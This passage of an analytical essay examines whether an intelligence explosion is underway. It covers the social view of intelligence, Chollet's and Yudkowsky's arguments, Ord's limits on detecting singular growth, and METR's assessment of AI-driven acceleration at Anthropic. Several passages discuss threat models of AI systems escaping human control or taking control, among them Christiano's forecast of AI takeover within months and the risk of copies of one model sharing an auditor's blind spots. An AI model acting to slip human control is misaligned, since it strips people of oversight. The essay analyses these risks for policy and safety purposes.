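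In the other experiment, they trained a small model on the same kind of puzzle and rewarded it only for right answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and questions and disagreements became more frequent in its reasoning although nobody rewarded them. Practice beforehand on written dialogues also helped more than practice on monologues about the same problems. In one small model, accuracy late in training was 40% after dialogues and about 18% after monologues.

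These results make it likely that text with questions, doubts and changes of mind helps a model solve problems. They are weaker evidence that the model reasons as a society. The judge counted phrases like "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict of perspectives, but a person doing sums alone says the same thing. Kim and colleagues found that the judge was good at counting speakers in real debates, but those debates had two to eight participants, so the check doesn't show how the judge would treat one person thinking aloud. The surprise pattern also made the model check its results much more often, and a randomly chosen conversational pattern improved accuracy by only about four points more than a pattern with no link to conversation. Much of the gain may therefore come from the model doubting its first answer.

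In the training experiment, disagreements became more common, but attempts to reconcile the competing ideas hardly increased. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that the approaches compete instead of working together.

Evans and colleagues write that the conversational structure "causally accounts" for the advantage of reasoning models on hard tasks. The study by Kim and colleagues doesn't support so strong a claim. The experiments that tested causation used small models on number puzzles and, in one further test, false political headlines. For the two large models, the evidence consists of statistical associations. Kim and colleagues are more careful, and decline to say whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining a discussion.

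The evidence about societies of separate agents is even thinner. Evans and colleagues point to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, as an early sign of what is coming. *Autoreflection* (2026), which examines writing from the site, calls that writing a "uniquely messy corpus" and warns that some of the supposed agents could be people pretending. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, treat the question as open. Human groups benefit from having more workers and from having members who know different things. Current groups of AI agents benefit mostly from having more workers, because the agents are often copies of one model with different instructions.

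Even if this argument succeeded completely, it would not answer Good's question of whether machines can design better machines. Human researchers chose the rewards and ran the training that produced the conversations in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and the model did not use them to design its successor.

### Chollet's sceptical version

In 2017 Chollet published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Like Tyler, he held that the loop has been running for a long time, and he drew the opposite lesson from it. Yudkowsky quotes most of the argument in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), MIRI being the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It runs roughly as follows:

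1. Intelligence depends on its surroundings. A person raised outside human culture does not develop human intelligence, and a gifted person 10,000 years ago had few words and no books to work with.
2. No individual could build an AI alone. Civilization will build it, using books, mathematics and computers that countless people have contributed.
3. A superhuman AI will therefore be no more able to build something greater than itself than any of us is. It will add its share to civilization, as people do.
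4. Civilization already improves its own ability to solve problems, and the result has been linear progress. Physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, although far more people worked on it.
5. So better brains will not change the pace much.

Chollet attributed the fourth point to bottlenecks. When one part of a system improves, the other parts hold it back, and the parts have more trouble communicating. He thought this was true of every self-improving system, including robots that help make better robots, empires that use conquests to conquer more, and investors who earn returns on their returns.

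The last example, compound interest, is a poor choice because it is exponential. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the world economy, which has grown exponentially because people keep finding ways around bottlenecks. He concedes that science has progressed roughly linearly in recent decades and blames bureaucracy, but he gives no evidence for this in the reply. Thorstad's explanation, that ideas become harder to find like fish in an overfished pond, is at least as good.

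Yudkowsky cites the game of Go against the third step. People had built up knowledge of the game over many generations, and no single person could have reinvented that knowledge and then beaten the best players. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, surpassed all of it in three days by playing against itself, without any human games to learn from. So a single system can sometimes surpass the knowledge a civilization has accumulated.

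Go suits this kind of learning because the rules settle who has won and a computer can play millions of games without interacting with the outside world. The program's design stayed fixed while it learned, and Genewein and colleagues use its close relative AlphaZero as an example of improvement through data alone. The program's success is therefore good evidence against Chollet's claim that a single system can't get past civilization, but it isn't evidence that a system can redesign itself.

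Chollet's fifth step matters most, and the others don't establish it. Even if progress was linear, it was linear with human brains doing the work. He tries to fill this gap by claiming that our brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if AI researchers thought a thousand times as fast but still had to wait for their computers, and guesses that progress might be 50 times as fast. The number is made up, but Chollet's argument only works if progress would barely speed up, which is hard to believe when AI researchers spend much of the working day thinking and writing code.

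### Business as usual

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, takes a position between Tyler's and Chollet's. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that we are in an intelligence explosion already "and have been for decades". He counts the Industrial Revolution and the first compilers (programs that translate code into machine instructions) as steps in the same process of automation. He said that, seen from space, this would look like a firecracker going off in slow motion. He also said that he couldn't find a separate bump from computers or mobile phones in the figures for economic output, and he expects the same to be true of AI.

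*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a commentary on the interview, calls this position weird. Karpathy agreed when Patel asked whether he meant a "hyper-exponential" trend, but the economy's growth rate has barely changed since 1900. Calling that an explosion stretches the word to cover anything that grows at a steady rate, such as a savings account.

### Who does the designing

Genewein and colleagues separate three ways in which a system can improve itself, and the separation sorts out much of this dispute. They name them after processes in human history:

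- *Genetic* improvement changes the design of the thinker. For people this means genes, and for AI systems it means their code and hardware.
- *Memetic* improvement adds to the stock of things that save others from having to think again, such as proofs, tools and textbooks.
- *Cooperative* improvement comes from dividing up the work. Einstein could not have found general relativity if he had spent his days gathering food, even with every textbook he needed.

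Since modern humans appeared, nearly all the improvement has been of the second and third kinds, because human genes change so slowly. The explosions that Evans and colleagues describe after the first primates are of these kinds, and so is most of Tyler's symbiosis. AI systems can improve in all three ways. Because their design can be changed quickly and in detail, Genewein and colleagues think the first kind could matter much more for them than it has for us.

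An institution such as a ministry can train its staff, replace them, or give them better forms to fill in, but it can't improve the kind of brain they have. Defenders of the social view could fairly reply that the institution is the thinker and its staff are only parts, so reorganizing the institution redesigns the thinker. This explains how a grain office could be cleverer than its scribes. But rearranging parts that never improve brings large gains at first and then smaller ones, whereas a society of AI agents could rearrange itself and improve its parts as well.

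Good's argument depended on this difference. Computers already help with design, as Tyler points out, but people still direct the work. Tyler's account puts the research team with strong AI tools, one of the borderline cases near human level, well inside the explosion, while on Good's account the team hasn't reached it. The important question is whether it ever will.

A definition should also help to tell one future from another. Tyler's covers everything since the first brains, including the 190,000 years or so in which human technology hardly changed, so accepting it doesn't help anyone predict whether the next decade will bring 2% growth or a thousandfold increase in research. Evans and colleagues do better by predicting that the next explosion will come from a wide society of people and agents. That prediction would fail if a single laboratory's systems improved one another in isolation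 and pulled far ahead of everyone else.

### What hangs on the word

Evans and colleagues think that people who imagine a "monolithic singularity" will favor policies to prevent a technology that may never exist, and will neglect the rules for the mixed societies of humans and AI that are already forming.

Evans and colleagues base their proposals on this social view of intelligence. Developers now correct AI models largely by having people rate their answers, which they compare to a parent correcting a child. They doubt that this can work for billions of agents. Human societies rely instead on roles. A courtroom works because everybody knows what a judge, an attorney and a jury do, whoever fills those roles. Evans and colleagues want similar roles for AI agents, and AI systems that check one another. A labour department's system might audit a company's hiring software for unfair effects,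 and a court's system might examine the risk assessments that another branch of government uses.

These ideas are sensible even if they are wrong about the explosion. The checks do have a weakness, because people can make many copies of one AI model. If the department and the company both rent copies of the same model, the auditor may share the blind spot it is supposed to find. Two human auditors are less likely to have this problem because they grew up in different families and make different mistakes.

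The claim about mistaken policy is harder to accept. Evans and colleagues don't say which policies they mean. A rule that developers must test a powerful model before release would apply just as well to a model that will work among many other agents. The two possible errors also differ in their consequences. If governments prepare for one runaway system and get a society of agents that develops gradually, they will have wasted some effort but can still write rules for the agents. If they prepare for the gradual society and one laboratory's systems quickly get far ahead, there may be no time to build the institutions, since courts and markets took centuries to develop.

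The word matters more if it leads people to expect the future to resemble the past. Yudkowsky calls one version of this mistake "precedented, therefore harmless". For example, someone might conclude that governments could manage a supernova because hydrogen bombs also release great heat by fusing light elements, and governments have kept those out of terrorists' hands. Calling both things by one name wouldn't make a supernova as manageable as a bomb.

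Good's intelligence explosion differs from earlier growth of intelligence in its risk to human control. Language, writing and bureaucracy gave some people enormous power over others, but people still staffed all the offices and wrote all the rules. Humanity as a whole could not lose control to its own institutions in the way it could to machines that design their successors. Good recognized this risk when he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how to control it.

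The danger exists whether there is one machine or many. Yudkowsky says it matters little whether a system consists of one agent or a hundred, as long as it behaves coherently from the outside. Karpathy, who expects no sudden break, still thinks a gradual loss of control and understanding is the most likely outcome. He pictures many competing systems, each acting for somebody, with results nobody wants. The society that Evans and colleagues describe raises the same problem, because most of its minds would not be human.

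The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* likens a possible union of people and AI to the fusion of two microbes that produced the complex cell, and says the outcome would depend on governance. Taken literally, this is the least comforting of the comparisons, because one of those microbes became the mitochondrion, which supplies our cells with energy but has kept only a few of its own genes and can no longer live outside the cell.

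## How one could tell that the explosion has begun

Tyler thinks the explosion began with the first brains, so he doesn't need a test for its arrival. Anyone who uses the term only for Good's process needs a way to recognize it, because AI progress can also speed up for ordinary reasons. If a company doubles its staff and computers, for example, its models may well improve faster even though no model has designed anything.

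The cleanest test would be to hold the number of people and computers working on AI fixed for a year or two and see whether progress slowed. A slowdown would mean that people and money had been driving progress, while a steady or faster pace would mean that the AI systems had. No company is likely to run this experiment, so the evidence has to be indirect, and much of it is inside the companies.

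### Why a stretch of data can't settle the matter

The obvious sign is a growth rate that keeps rising. Ord gives an example in which some measure of intelligence grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the rate keeps rising by ten points a month, capability grows as e^(0.05t²), where t is the number of months. After two years it is about three trillion times its starting level. It stays finite at every date, although someone who knew only the continuous models would expect such growth to reach infinity at a finite date.

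Another series can start with slower growth and still run to infinity. The second series below has a growth rate of 50% divided by the number of months left before month six. Both rows show the monthly growth rate at each moment.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's series | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Second series | 10% | 12.5% | 16.7% | 25% | 50% | infinite |

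Someone who stopped recording after month four would have picked the wrong series as the explosive one.

Ord's first negative result is that a finite run of data can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion with singular growth unless we assume what form the growth takes. Whether growth is singular depends on how it responds to capability at every level, including levels nobody has reached, and a weak stretch now can be made up later. Such data can still be evidence, according to Ord. If a 10% gain in capability raises the speed of growth by more than 10%, that is some evidence for an explosion, and if it raises the speed by less, that is some evidence against one. He would also look at whether this response is getting stronger, and at how far and how quickly the generation time can fall. But near the borderline tiny differences decide the outcome, and our measurements of intelligence are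 rough.

Good's explosion doesn't have to reach infinity, so Ord's result leaves open the more modest question of whether AI has made AI research much faster. A rising growth rate can mislead here, because a total can grow at a rising rate while each of its parts grows at a steady one. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the total's growth rate moved towards Anthropic's as Anthropic became a larger part of it. If one company starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 10 and grows tenfold, their total grows about 4.2-fold in the first year, then 5.1, 6.6 and 8.2-fold.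 Neither company has sped up, and the total can never grow faster than the tenfold rate of the faster company.

### The scale can change the shape of the curve

Ord's second negative result is that the same progress can look super-exponential on one scale and not on another. In his example, the logarithm of capability is 0.05 after one month, 0.2 after two, 0.45 after three and 0.8 after four. On this scale, growth slows from 300% to 125% to 78% a month. Neither scale is wrong, and researchers haven't agreed on how to attach numbers to intelligence, even where they agree which of two systems is more intelligent.

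Singular growth depends much less on this choice, because if a quantity grows past every limit by some date, so does its logarithm. But some measures can go to infinity without an intelligence explosion. A system that gets 90% of its tasks right fails on average once in ten tasks, and one that gets 99% right fails once in a hundred. The average number of tasks between failures therefore goes to infinity as the success rate reaches 100%.

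Ord thinks the best-known graph of AI progress has this weakness. The graph, from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, shows each model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A model with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in the test, but it could still be poor at learning on the job or coming up with original ideas.

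The graph became hard to read long before that. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. This was double the estimate for the previous leader, released only two months earlier, and looked like a striking acceleration. But the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence for an upper limit. Lee concludes that the acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact.

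### The share of research that AI leads

One can measure how much of the work AI models do, rather than how capable they are. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that Claude, its family of models, "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic produced these figures itself, using its own models to make the ratings, so they are best read as a rough indication of direction.

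Two figures are also too few to determine how the share will grow. A straight line through them reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. If the share instead follows an S-curve, as the spread of new techniques often does, it passes 90% in February 2027. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the research by mid-2027 and nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

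Even an accurate index would not show how much AI speeds up research. If AI systems that led 26% of the work also supplied 26% of the effort, and nothing else changed, progress would be about 1.35 times as fast as with people alone. The true speed-up could be larger, because a researcher who directs ten AI agents still leads the project, and the index does not count the agents' contribution. The index is therefore better for detecting the crossover, after which AI systems drive most of their own improvement, than for measuring how much AI helps people now.

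Other figures from the company have the opposite fault. Anthropic's typical engineer now merges eight times as much code as in 2021–2025, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Tom's Hardware reports another Anthropic test, in which each new model has to speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and the then unreleased Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. That is a large gain, but on a single task with easily checked results, the kind on which AI systems do best. Nobody outside the company had audited these figures, which it published days after filing to go public.

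### An outside look at Anthropic

The best outside evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks on the assessment, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and headcount. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

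METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The public version of the argument relies mainly on an internal variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. Since October 2025, scores on this variant had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

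That interval understates the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included all developers' models. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Including unreleased models also makes it much harder to argue that there was only a single jump, at Mythos, with the old pace before and after. As thezvi points out, someone who looks only at released models can make that argument.

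Ord's warning about scales also applies here. If points on the index work like Elo points in chess, steady progress in points is already exponential growth, and METR has found exponential growth that sped up. One very good new tool could cause such a speedup. In an explosion, the growth rate would have to keep rising, and a single year of faster growth is too short to show whether it does.

#### How much of it is due to AI

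METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious rival explanation, did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might show rivals how to go faster. He wrote that he shared many of METR's conclusions, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

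invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, adds that a company about to sell shares gains from appearing to accelerate. That is a fair caution, but Anthropic also had a reason to report less. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes it, Anthropic crosses the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and when automated research is a plausible cause.

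For months the company said it had not quite reached that threshold. In August its public risk report put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In September the system card released with Claude Opus 5.5 still reported no sustained doubling. By early November the company was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought it already had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already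 crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Much of this debate is over differences smaller than the measurement error. For example, an estimate of 1.97 with an uncertainty of several tenths either way is not meaningfully different from an estimate of 2.

### What a doubling would require

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the researchers' output. Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the "compute multipliers" that researchers find, which are better methods that get more out of the same computation.

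*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and that better algorithms add a threefold gain. An informal estimate from Anthropic adds roughly another factor of 3 for improvements made after the main training run. Together these make about 40-fold a year, of which researchers' ideas supply 9-fold, the product of the two factors of 3. Doubling the pace would mean 40 times 40, or about 1,600-fold a year. If compute still grows only 4.5-fold, ideas have to supply the remaining factor of about 360. Going from 9-fold to 360-fold a year means finding improvements 2.7 times as fast, which is within Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3.

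To get from ideas to labour, Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and the computers for their experiments matter equally. With no extra computers, labour then has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or about sevenfold. She raises this to roughly tenfold because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. She compares the increase to a bubble in which every researcher experiences ten days for each day outside, rather than to hiring ten times as many people, who would get in one another's way.

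Her assumption of equal weights strongly affects the result. If experiments matter three times as much as labour, labour must be more than fifty times as productive to give the same 2.7. If labour matters three times as much as experiments, less than four times is enough. She presents the tenfold figure as very uncertain.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier for Mythos 5. Cotra notes that this closely matches her estimate. But self-reports are poor evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey in May and found that it gave little information about the level of risk, because its sample was small, its questions and framing were coarse, and people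 find it hard to give calibrated answers.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written in April, explains what such numbers should mean. A fourfold gain means that the company would do equally well if it stopped using AI and its technical staff could fit four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, into every hour. The author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached even that. People who say "12 times" may be thinking of the tasks they now hand over and forgetting the ones that take as long as before. Either they are exaggerating, the doubling is partly due to causes other than AI, or Redwood's doubts have gone out of date in seven months.

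### The time between rounds

Ord would watch the generation time more closely than any of these figures, because in his model it determines whether growth becomes singular. He suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report it, especially for the long first stage of training and the later stage in which models are trained on problems with checkable answers.

For now, outsiders must rely mostly on the dates of models. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models that METR identified, whose training ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. The short gap of one or two months between models is a generation time only if each model helped in an important way to make the next, and a company can train several models side by side that all depend on the same earlier one. The blog post *2027*, by therandomarchivist, reports that Google's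 chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors on 28 October, without giving a number, that AI was already speeding up training and release.

Shorter gaps can have other causes. invertedpassion thinks that perhaps the largest is an industry, worth about $10 billion, that builds simulated workplaces for AI models to practise in. An expert in, say, company buyouts designs a realistic task with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. Laboratories buy such environments by the thousand, which increases an input to AI development. The process becomes self-improving only as AI agents take over the design of the environments, which invertedpassion argues has begun in a crude form.

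### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cotra concludes from her model that if a workforce became ten times as productive and then stayed there, progress would speed up at first but later slow down again, because ideas get harder to find. Even keeping progress at twice the old pace would require the help from AI to keep growing. The feedback sustains itself when a better model adds enough research to produce the next improvement at least as quickly as the last, without more people or chips.

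In September 2026 the economist Tom Cunningham and his co-authors estimated that the feedback was not yet strong enough for an intelligence explosion. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar view, which Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes. They accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress costs more research money than the last, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Such estimates depend on how one measures a unit of progress, and this is where Ord's second result weakens them most. On a scale where later points are worth more, the returns to the same spending would fall more slowly, or not at all.

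METR's evidence points the other way, though less firmly than its estimate of the pace. METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would stop progress in the next twelve months. But it says its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. A year without a visible limit is consistent with either self-sustaining growth or a temporary burst that hasn't yet ended.

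An economy-wide sign would be the jump in total research effort that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts once AI labour rivals human labour. If human effort grows 5% a year and AI effort about 25-fold, roughly as the paper's figures imply, and AI effort starts at a thousandth of the human total, then total effort grows 7% in the first year, 61% in the second and 870% in the third. The first year's growth would be easy to dismiss as a good year, and the change would be nearly complete by the time the sign was unmistakable.

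### Declarations and doubts

Some people in the industry don't think we need to wait for a sign that the explosion has begun. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, declared in 2026 that the singularity had begun, but he sees it as a single exponential with no tipping point. His view is close to Kurzweil's accelerating change and Karpathy's slow-motion firecracker. If the singularity is defined this way, it doesn't matter whether people or machines do the designing.

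Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has also declared that the singularity has begun. Yet on 28 September he and others, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, published a paper that treats an intelligence explosion as still to come. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that they say automating AI research could trigger one, and that they urge governments to act. The two positions are consistent if "singularity" includes the approach to runaway feedback and "intelligence explosion" means only the feedback itself, which is nearer to Good's sense.

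The doubters have the strictest definition. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is arguing against a fast take-off, in which self-improving AI suddenly races ahead. Noahpinion reduces his case to four points:

1. OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short stretches of the research process.
2. Each gain in capability buys a smaller speed-up than the last.
3. Faster progress therefore needs exponentially more money and computing power.
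4. There is no sign yet that AI progress has accelerated.

Later evidence has weakened Naam's fourth point the most. He wrote six weeks before METR's assessment, when the public record gave the point reasonable support, and it still has some support if one prefers the estimate of 1.4 for all developers. His first point has held up better. METR heard that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, though it saw "some signs" that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. McCandlish reads the assessment as saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. So Naam and METR roughly agree that people still lead the research, but disagree about how much that limits its speed.

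The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI improved very suddenly at mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026, he says, one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. He thinks AI research is similar, with many easy gains available to anyone persistent enough to pursue them. The comparison is weaker for ideas that need experiments. A computer can often check a proof quickly, but the only way to find out whether a training method works at full scale may be to run it for weeks at great expense.

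METR's assessment changed several forecasters' views. Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that human evolution gives no reason to expect a sudden leap in AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI systems might take control within six to twelve months, and wants a pause. thezvi puts the chance that a system able to automate all AI research arrives in 2027 at a little under one half, and warns that people who compare such dates often mean different events, such as full automation of AI research or a system that can do any job done on a computer.

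The paper by Hinton and his co-authors warns that the time to act may run out if AI begins improving itself, and Olson (2026) takes the headline of *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* from that warning. If they are right, a government that waits until everyone agrees could act too late. Ord has shown that a finite run of data can't provide proof, so the government would have to choose in advance which signs to act on, such as a measured doubling that lasts or a generation time below some number of weeks, and accept that it might act on a false alarm.
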